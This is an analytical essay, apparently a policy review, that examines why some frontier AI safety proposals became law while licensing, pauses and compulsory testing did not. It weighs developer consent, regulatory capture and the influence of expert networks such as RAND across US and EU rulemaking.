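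A licence, as Anderljung and colleagues use the term, is required of every developer in a defined group, and releasing a model without one is illegal. No American rule requires such a licence, so licensing remains "not adopted", even if the critics are right about the pressure on OpenAI. Early government access to models is "practised", as it already was under CAISI's agreements.

The critics are still right that the government has gained power over model releases. It delayed one model with a request and removed two others with a letter, and both companies lost weeks of sales. June's events do not show how far that power extends, because OpenAI complied and Anthropic had no legal choice. It would be better tested if a developer released a covered model against the government's wishes. If officials then used export controls again, it would be very hard to defend calling the arrangement "voluntary".

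The 2026 system also lacks most of what *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed alongside a licence. Under the order, the standard is classified and the developer has no guaranteed hearing. Officials need not share their assessment with the company, and the order creates no right to challenge it in court. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

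Developers might train models to game a known test, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret but not the standard. Tillipman suggests that CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside testers, while the NSA contributes classified information about threats. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

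Anthropic took a similar position while its models were offline. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### Proposals for compulsory testing

By the end of June, both leading companies had asked for compulsory testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act. He wanted the government to go beyond Trump's order and require tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

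OpenAI's June blueprint would require evaluations for severe risks. It would also make a strengthened CAISI the government's main body for testing frontier models and for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important duties depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. Any testing law would face this problem. CAISI could not fairly hold back a model for failing a test until somebody had agreed on the test and the passing score. It would also need many more staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months.

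Several members of Congress have proposed federal rules, often tied to limits on state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senator Maria Cantwell produced a framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that such a law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules. These remain proposals, and Congress has not made testing compulsory.

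### Pacing the frontier

In July the debate moved from testing models to slowing their development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not set a date for doing so.

Amodei then published his first essay on the subject in September. He called for every company to accept embedded outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do, and for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. He also called for cooperation with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed the call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

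The White House responded with another voluntary agreement, closer to the Seoul commitments than to a pause. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and said that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarised the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

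*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the September ideas into an outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under this outline, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

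Such a wait would still allow very fast progress. If nothing else held a company back, it could take about four large steps a year with 90-day waits, or about six with 60-day waits. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it starts improving its successor. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

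The power to block training resembles a licence, except that a developer can proceed without approval until the government stops it. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through, whereas a slow licensing office would delay harmless ones. Congress may find a blocking power easier to accept than licensing, but it depends much more on officials learning of a risky training run in time.

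Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a short piece in the conservative magazine National Review, also reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The capture objection is strongest against evaluators and risk assessments, because their costs would burden a small company close to the frontier more than Anthropic or OpenAI. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would delay the company with the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up. Sacks's earlier worry about China applies to both, since an American law could not slow a Chinese developer.

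On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure was pretraining loss. Kaplan's objections to that measure do not rule out shared limits.

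The design resembles METR's original proposal, with a stop that depends on safeguards, but all the leading developers would have to observe it together. That would remove Anthropic's main reason for weakening its pledge, the fear that less careful competitors would continue. It would also require each company to trust the others' measurements. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could raise antitrust problems unless a government approved it.

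None of these pacing proposals legally binds any company or government. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so that part is "practised" at one company. The waiting period, the blocking power and OpenAI's shared limits are "not adopted".

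## The view that proposals pass when leading developers can accept them

One explanation is that safety frameworks became law, while licences and pauses did not, because leading companies could accept only the frameworks. On the strongest version of this view, a proposal becomes law if it requires what leading companies already do, costs them little and leaves the important decisions to them. Otherwise, legislators drop the provisions that don't meet these conditions, or the bill fails.

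Leading developers' acceptance is likely to matter because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and legislators depend on them for much of the information needed to write a workable rule. The companies are also easy to organise. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies an old argument from economics that voters with diffuse interests will not compete effectively with an industry that a law affects directly. He therefore expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, which is one reason he opposes most laws written for a particular technology.

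### The CSIS comparison

The fullest evidence for the view comes from CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026. It compared six state bills (California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630) with the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic published in July 2025. Four duties appear in all nine:

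- adopt a safety framework;
- assess the risks a model might pose;
- take measures to reduce those risks;
- publish the framework, with redactions if necessary.

Security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, appear in every text except Anthropic's.

Other measures disappeared, including SB 1047's shutdown duty and New York's ban on deploying high-risk models. No later state bill in the comparison copied SB 1047's duties for companies that rent out computing clusters. New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

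This fits the view well, but the nine frameworks are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Anthropic wrote one of them, and companies probably negotiated the wording of the Seoul commitments, so the list of common duties could not go beyond what companies had offered. Of the six state bills, three have become law and only SB 1047 has clearly failed. California's legislature passed that bill despite strong industry opposition, but the governor vetoed it.

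CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts quickly moving towards California's text once that state had settled on a less controversial version. Some of the agreement between states may therefore come from copying California rather than from separate negotiations with companies.

The three conditions also differ in how well they predict what passed, and existing practice predicts it rather badly. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to withhold models whose risks they judged unacceptable, but New York dropped a similar duty from its bill. Anthropic's pledge to pause was company policy from 2023 until February 2026, and no legislature copied it. Incident reporting became law in California and New York even though Anthropic's model law did not include it.

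Developers' control over the decision seems to matter more. A developer can rewrite its own framework, but under a statutory ban on deploying dangerous models, a regulator or court could decide that the developer had misjudged the danger. Low cost also helps, but it isn't enough. New York removed whistleblower protection even though CSIS describes it as cheap and highly effective.

### What Anthropic offered

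Anthropic's model law is the clearest record of what a leading developer was willing to accept at a particular time. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company asked for rules that were "lightweight and flexible" and applied only to the largest developers. These developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a summary of test results with each new model. The framework would cover risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

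Under Anthropic's legal outline, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, companies would certify their own compliance. A state or federal attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to correct a violation. The outline did not require outside audits or incident reports.

SB 53 became law less than three months later and has the same core. Anthropic said it endorsed the law partly because it left developers flexibility in how to carry out their safety measures. The experts advising Governor Newsom had already recommended transparency in June 2025, so the resemblance doesn't show that legislators copied the company.

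California's SB 53 went further than Anthropic's proposal by covering cyberattacks and requiring incident reports, but it was less demanding in other ways. Anthropic had suggested that the rules might start at about $100 million in annual revenue, while SB 53's framework requirement starts at $500 million. Anthropic also proposed requiring each company to name an officer responsible for its framework. CSIS found that many of the nine texts have no such requirement and thought industry resistance might be one reason. If so, the resistance came from other companies, and Anthropic's support was not enough to get the requirement into those texts.

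Anthropic wrote that its proposal resembled its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures later. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports a less flattering explanation from a former congressional staffer, that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Either motive would lead a company to support the same bill.

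Anthropic (2026) asked for much more in the framework it published in June, eleven months after its first proposal. The framework would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and could publish its disagreements. Developers would also have to report incidents within 15 days. The framework sets out several ways to block or deter unsafe models, including letting an agency bar a developer from deploying further models until it corrects a violation.

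An explanation based on developers' consent has to specify which developers must consent, and when. Otherwise it is circular, because whether companies could accept a bill is inferred from whether it passed. Public statements are an imperfect guide to what companies will accept. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a survey of company positions based on public sources, gives the same impression.

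### Lobbying over the EU Code

In Europe, the companies had unusually direct leverage because they could refuse to sign the Code of Practice. A Code without signatures would have embarrassed the European Commission. In early 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

These threats appear in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups based on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers. It found that the Commission invited developers to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while some 350 other organisations had no access. In the general meetings, those organisations' representatives had to submit questions in advance through an app and could not unmute themselves. The European Commission's *First workshop for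 general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the separate workshops by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to developers. That is a fair reason to consult developers, but it doesn't justify giving the other organisations so little chance to reply.

The strongest evidence for this view is a change that Google and Microsoft both requested. They asked, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination move from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the drafters moved it in the third draft. The drafters may have had their own reasons, but a specific request followed by the requested change is better evidence of influence than a general similarity between a law and a company's policy.

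The US government pressed the Commission too, sending a letter opposing the Code through its mission to the EU, Euronews (2025) reported. In June 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and more than 40 academics and civil society groups warned the Commission not to give in to industry, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*.

The industry also lost some of these disputes. An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to giving outside evaluators broad access to models. It suggested independent research and rewards for finding bugs after release instead. Another, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, argued that compulsory third-party risk assessments could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The final Code kept outside evaluation, with two exceptions.

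IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament. He said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions".

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic then committed to signing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Google's decision suggests that a threat not to sign is partly a bargaining position. Legislators who take such threats literally will remove more from a proposal than they need to.

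The safety chapter may have survived partly because companies cared more about copyright. A participant from an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. If that is right, the burden of the safety duties was small enough for companies to accept.

### A useful filter or regulatory capture?

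Developers' objections could benefit the public by removing rules that would not work, since developers know which tests exist and which duties would waste their engineers' time. But needing their consent could also amount to regulatory capture, with only rules that are harmless to developers surviving.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and good laws that they successfully lobbied for.

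In January and February 2024, 17 AI policy experts were interviewed about how companies influence policy. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. In one example of agenda-setting, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China.

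Most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. But they spoke before any of the state laws passed, and the researchers chose them partly through personal referrals. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how often they succeed.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* has a similar limit. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 ways companies and governments can bend regulation, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The choice of articles clearly affects how often lobbying appears, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

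People also use "capture" for opposite complaints. In the classic economic theory, established companies want strict rules because these keep out smaller rivals. David Sacks made this kind of accusation when he criticised Amodei's proposals. Most of the experts in the interview study feared instead that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades.

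The state laws support the fear that rules will be weak. The revenue tests in California and New York exempt smaller companies from the framework duties, so the laws do little to keep small rivals out. An industry can try to prevent regulation by warning that regulators will serve big companies, a lobbying tactic that a post on the forum LessWrong calls "reverse regulatory capture."

A better way to choose between the two readings is to check whether a workable version of what legislators removed was available. Some company objections hold up under this test. For example, one of the lobbying papers on the Code criticised a requirement to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours, which would have rewarded effort whether or not it made models safer.

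Outside evaluation is a harder case because companies can fairly say that few qualified evaluators exist. But the EU dealt with the shortage by adding an exception to its Code, and Illinois did so by delaying its audits until 2028. The Code was already public when California's legislators deleted their own requirement in 2025. They could have copied its exception, so the shortage does not justify removing the requirement altogether.

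The removal of New York's ban on deploying high-risk models looks most like capture, because companies had already made a similar promise at the Seoul summit. There is still a case for leaving the ban out, since nobody has agreed on how to measure an unacceptable risk and a court might define it badly. But if the promise is too vague to enforce, it also gives the public little protection as a voluntary commitment.

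No test of this kind can fully settle the matter, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. Someone who gives more weight to innovation will see developers' influence as a useful filter, while someone more worried about catastrophe will see it as capture.

### Did researchers create the practice?

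A more basic objection to explaining adoption by company consent is that consent may be one of the steps by which safety researchers' ideas became law. Safety researchers designed much of the industry practice that legislators later copied, including the safety framework itself. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The executive was describing company influence, but METR helped develop the idea behind such policies, so the same events could count as influence by METR.

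*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, matched company policies to the third draft of the EU Code. By then, researchers had shaped those policies and companies had lobbied over two earlier drafts, so we can't tell whether a match reflects researchers' influence, company lobbying or both.

The objection is right that the ideas came largely from researchers, but developers' consent still mattered because companies had a good deal of influence over which parts were adopted. California, for example, kept METR's framework and left out the pause.

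Compute thresholds are a partial exception. Before Executive Order 14110, companies did not accept legal duties at a set number of operations, so the order could not have simply codified existing practice. But reporting took little effort, and employees of leading developers had co-written the paper that suggested the same threshold.

The clearest evidence against the consent view would be a costly duty enacted while all the leading developers opposed it. The EU AI Act comes closest. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how large technology companies, with support from major member states, campaigned to limit the regulation of models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Act nevertheless requires the largest developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. The group also says that negotiators severely weakened these duties in December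 2023 and left important details to the voluntary Code, so the companies got much of what they wanted in the content of the rules, although they failed to prevent them. Illinois's audit duty would be a clearer example if the leading developers had jointly opposed it.

A company practice that became law although no safety researcher or advocate had asked for it would be evidence in the other direction, because it would show that a measure can pass with developers' consent and no outside help. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for compulsory federal testing since June 2026, and researchers also support it, but Congress has not yet passed it. Six months is too short to count as a failure. If the next Congress also declines, the combined support of researchers and two leading developers will not have been enough.

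## The view that expert networks and advocates carried proposals into law

A rival explanation of AI safety law starts with the experts and advocates who wrote proposals and persuaded legislators to consider them. Developers' objections can explain why legislators removed a clause, but not how the clause reached them. The strongest version of this view holds that a proposal succeeds when people whom officials trust bring them usable text while the officials are still deciding what to do, and that without such people even a good proposal is not taken up.

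Some of the best support for this view comes from Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (July 2025), who had no reason to flatter the safety community. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving the White House, Ball said that when agencies sent in conflicting comments on a draft, the person who "holds the pen" chose between them. Senior staff worked to very short deadlines and wanted advice immediately. Ball had done most of his research for the plan before he took the job, and he thought the White House was a bad place to develop new policies. "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he said. He had wanted a section on agriculture but left it out because he had too few proposals he felt sure of.

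### What makes experts influential

Political scientists call this kind of group an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts whose knowledge policymakers rely on. Its members agree on what causes a problem, what counts as good evidence and what policy they want. One example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists who played a key role in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

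Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers, engineers and campaigners, whose main causes until then had been autonomous weapons, AI ethics and protests inside companies such as Google. He took five conditions for influence from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

- the issue is uncertain and politically prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
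- the field has "policy field coherence", meaning that it concerns technical systems, has respected quantitative data, and involves goals that fit those of existing institutions;
- the experts act early, or while officials are settling technical details;
- the experts are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents.

Belfield thought that AI broadly met all five conditions in 2020. He wrote that the community's window of influence "may be shrinking", though it was unlikely to close, because he expected the issue to lose its novelty and become more political. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was assessing a community he belonged to. The conditions are also somewhat vague, since nobody can say in advance how much access is enough, so they are more useful for comparing periods than for predicting whether a particular bill will pass.

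### Staff in Congress

Journalists have documented the experts' access most fully for Washington in 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October, described a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had largely set up the nonprofit the year before and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. By then, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for advanced models, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

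A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and Congress accepts the help because it has few technical experts. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. But it also said, in a document it last updated in August 2022, that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity".

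Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had worked on the licensing plan, and another senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The placements are good evidence that people from this network could reach legislators, but they don't establish that any fellow wrote a particular clause.

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

The evidence of actual drafting is stronger for RAND, an American think tank. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior scientist, Jeff Alstott, both worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a $5.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts.

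Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts for Executive Order 14110, particularly for Section 4, which set reporting requirements for developers of large models. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a hostile letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel six weeks before Biden signed it.

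RAND describes a smaller role. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND conducts research and shares it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Two years later, RAND said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. Cruz maintained that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's help with the drafting days before the signing. The accounts differ on Matheny's part and on how much RAND wrote, but in all of them its researchers contributed. Their contribution, acknowledged on both sides, is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between a paper and a law.

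RAND's access still doesn't establish where each provision of the order came from. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND research centre, told VentureBeat that his team had no direct part in the order. He pointed out that its provisions on protecting model weights were already in voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House months earlier. For those provisions, developers' consent is at least as good an explanation as RAND's access. None of these accounts identifies who chose the threshold of 10^26 operations.

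Nevo also objected to the suggestion that RAND had acted improperly by advising the government. "It is literally what we do," he said. The more serious complaint concerns RAND's funding. Schreckinger (2023) reports in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* that some RAND employees worried their organisation had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members are concerned about an AI catastrophe. RAND said that no funder could influence its findings. Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter Schreckinger interviewed, argued that a large funder can still affect which questions think tanks study. He also argued that people who disagreed with the focus on catastrophe had become reluctant to say so publicly.

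### The licensing proposal

The same people also promoted licensing, with a different result. Politico reported in October 2023 that Alstott had sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of a philanthropic network in April and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not yet final. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee. Senator Mitt Romney, who said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", later joined three other senators in proposing a licence for models above a compute threshold.

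The licensing proposal had a written text, trusted advocates, interested senators and good timing, but Congress never enacted it. The reporting duty took effect within months. The president could order reports without a vote in Congress, and reporting was a small burden on developers. The network's access can therefore explain how both proposals reached officials, but not why only one was adopted.

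The case also helps separate the experts' influence from that of the companies, which is difficult because the network had close ties to Anthropic. In September 2023, Matheny joined the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board, and the foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor. Critics suspected that the network was promoting rules that would protect such companies from competition. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licensing would entrench the few companies that could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would mainly burden rich developers, because smaller ones build less dangerous systems.

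But Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023, saying that it "looks like picking winners", so on this question, at least, Matheny and Alstott were not promoting Anthropic's stated position. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for OpenAI, which did support licensing at the time.

### The same experts in Europe and California

CSIS found a similar overlap between contributors to the EU Code of Practice and participants in California's debate. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began chairing the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote California's expert report. Many of the same civil society organisations took part in both Europe and the United States, and some had the same philanthropic funders. Lawmakers in different American states also coordinated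 their bills.

CSIS concludes that the rules developed together through the same people, and that the EU did not simply export its model. But largely the same companies also lobbied in each place. Shared experts and shared companies would both make the laws more alike, so the similarity of the laws does not show which had more influence.

The differences between the laws are more informative. Experts in both Europe and California recommended outside evaluation of models. The recommendation stayed in the Code, with exceptions, but California's legislators added it to SB 53 and then removed it. Independent experts led the drafting in Europe, so companies had to persuade them to change the text, whereas California's experts wrote a report and legislators decided what to use. Ball's remark about holding the pen fits this contrast well, although it was also easier to make the Code strict because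 companies could decline to sign it.

### How the conditions changed by 2025

Belfield's five conditions were more favourable in 2023 than in 2025, especially in the White House:

| Condition | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and prominent issue | Met. ChatGPT was new and few officials had firm views | Mostly met. The issue was still prominent, but many politicians and companies had taken sides |
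| Access | Met in the White House and Congress | Much weaker in the White House, still good in California and Brussels |
| Policy field coherence | Partly met. Officials could measure compute, but had little data on catastrophic harm | Partly met. Company tests supplied more data, but the federal government now put winning the AI race first |
| Early or technical stage | Met for the executive order | Met for the EU Code. State bills faced opponents who had already fought SB 1047 |
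| Credible and united experts | Partly met. The safety network largely agreed, but other AI researchers objected | Weaker. Investors and developers had organised against new rules |

The fifth condition was already doubtful in 2023. GovAI's survey had found almost unanimous agreement, but mostly within one network. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist outside that network who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would take up AI only once and would focus on the wrong problem, neglecting bias and other harms from systems already in use.

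The conditions correctly suggest that experts would have more influence on the 2023 executive order than on federal policy in 2025, but they are a poorer guide to what legislatures did. Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2023, when conditions most favored experts, while California and New York both passed one in 2025. The two state laws were much weaker than the bills their sponsors had started with. This could reflect experts' declining influence, but developers' resistance would explain it equally well.

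### Too few advocates?

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, accepts that experts need to reach officials but thinks the safety community mostly failed to do this. He argued in 2025 that it had at least three researchers for every advocate, and so had far more ideas than it could promote. Many were "orphaned", with nobody to turn them into a bill or contract and find a sponsor. He thought researchers could reasonably propose five to ten times as many policies as they drafted, since some would prove to be bad, but should not spend five to ten times as long proposing policies as drafting them.

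In drafting a model law, his own group had to settle a question that rarely comes up in research papers but that a legislator must answer before introducing a bill. When the group presented the law, people often asked which government department would run the proposed new office. The group learned that NIST, the federal standards agency, was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules, so it decided that the Commerce Department would need a new office for this.

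Green-Lowe listed eleven orphaned policies. Later events give his diagnosis mixed support in four cases:

- **Strict liability.** He wanted draft laws ready for every state. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois leave it out, and the EU is introducing it only through a general revision of its product liability rules.
- **Compulsory insurance.** None of the three state laws requires it. Green-Lowe admitted that his own group had never settled how much cover developers should carry, so a willing legislator would have had no figure to put in a bill.
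- **An antitrust waiver.** This would let competing developers agree on safety standards without fear of prosecution. Green-Lowe found that nobody had drafted the letter. The shared limits on AI capability that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed might need something similar.
- **Researchers' access to models.** He wanted a pledge for companies to sign that set out minimum access. Since then METR has gained much deeper access to some companies, but by negotiating with each of them.

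Insurance fits his account best, because the missing work was specific and would have been hard for a legislator to improvise. Researcher access fits it worst, since it grew through company practice without the pledge he wanted. Liability is ambiguous. SB 1047 had a fully drafted duty of care and a determined sponsor, but the governor vetoed it. California's audit clause also had drafted text and a sponsor, but legislators deleted it. More advocates would probably help with neglected technical proposals, but not much with those that powerful companies already oppose.

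Green-Lowe also had an interest in the conclusion, because he wanted funders to move money from research to groups like his own. But Ball's experience supports part of Green-Lowe's case. The Action Plan drew just over 10,000 public comments, and Ball found that the most useful ones were specific and practical, such as detailed suggestions on electricity for data centers.

Research on public comments also suggests that good evidence is not enough to get a proposal adopted. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. If evidence alone got proposals adopted, these groups should have a large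 advantage.

Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies adopted, but they also review studies of influence. Some found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a public comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect a rule from legal challenge. However, respondents in a survey of 115 former environmental regulators valued data and technical recommendations. Experts can therefore help officials through public comments, but commenting gives them much less control than RAND's researchers would have had if they wrote drafts for the White House.

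### Revocation and backlash

Experts had access to the administration that issued Executive Order 14110, but the next administration repealed it within hours of taking office (Fortune, 2025). The repeal is a strong objection to relying on friendly officials, but a weaker one to the claim that experts influence policy, because their work on the order had effects that outlasted it. CSIS notes that the order's compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators and remains the reference point for most state bills.

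The government's testing institute also survived, under the new name CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) had argued that such institutions were the safety community's main success because they built expertise without provoking much opposition. Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on them and pressed for binding rules later, when the dangers were easier to see. CAISI's survival supports his view that these institutions are durable. But it has lasted partly because companies take part voluntarily, so it cannot replace the binding rules he wanted to postpone.

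The network's visibility also made it easier for opponents to attack. Members of Congress warned NIST about a planned AI safety partnership with RAND, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. In his 2024 letter, Cruz accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor Americans and demanded the names of everyone there who had worked on the order.

The attention continued after Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used public records to show that Matheny, while in the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI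 experts. Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND despite the criticism, giving it another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

Leicht thought the fight over SB 1047 had done lasting damage, because its opponents now knew one another and could organise faster against the next bill. He doubted that advocates had improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028. Since he wrote, three states have passed frontier AI laws, but none is comprehensive, so he may still be right. It is less clear that the network's visibility caused the opposition. Companies and investors had enough reason to fight SB 1047's penalties and shutdown duty, whoever had proposed them. The funding stories gave them a useful argument, especially with Republicans, but were probably not their main motive.

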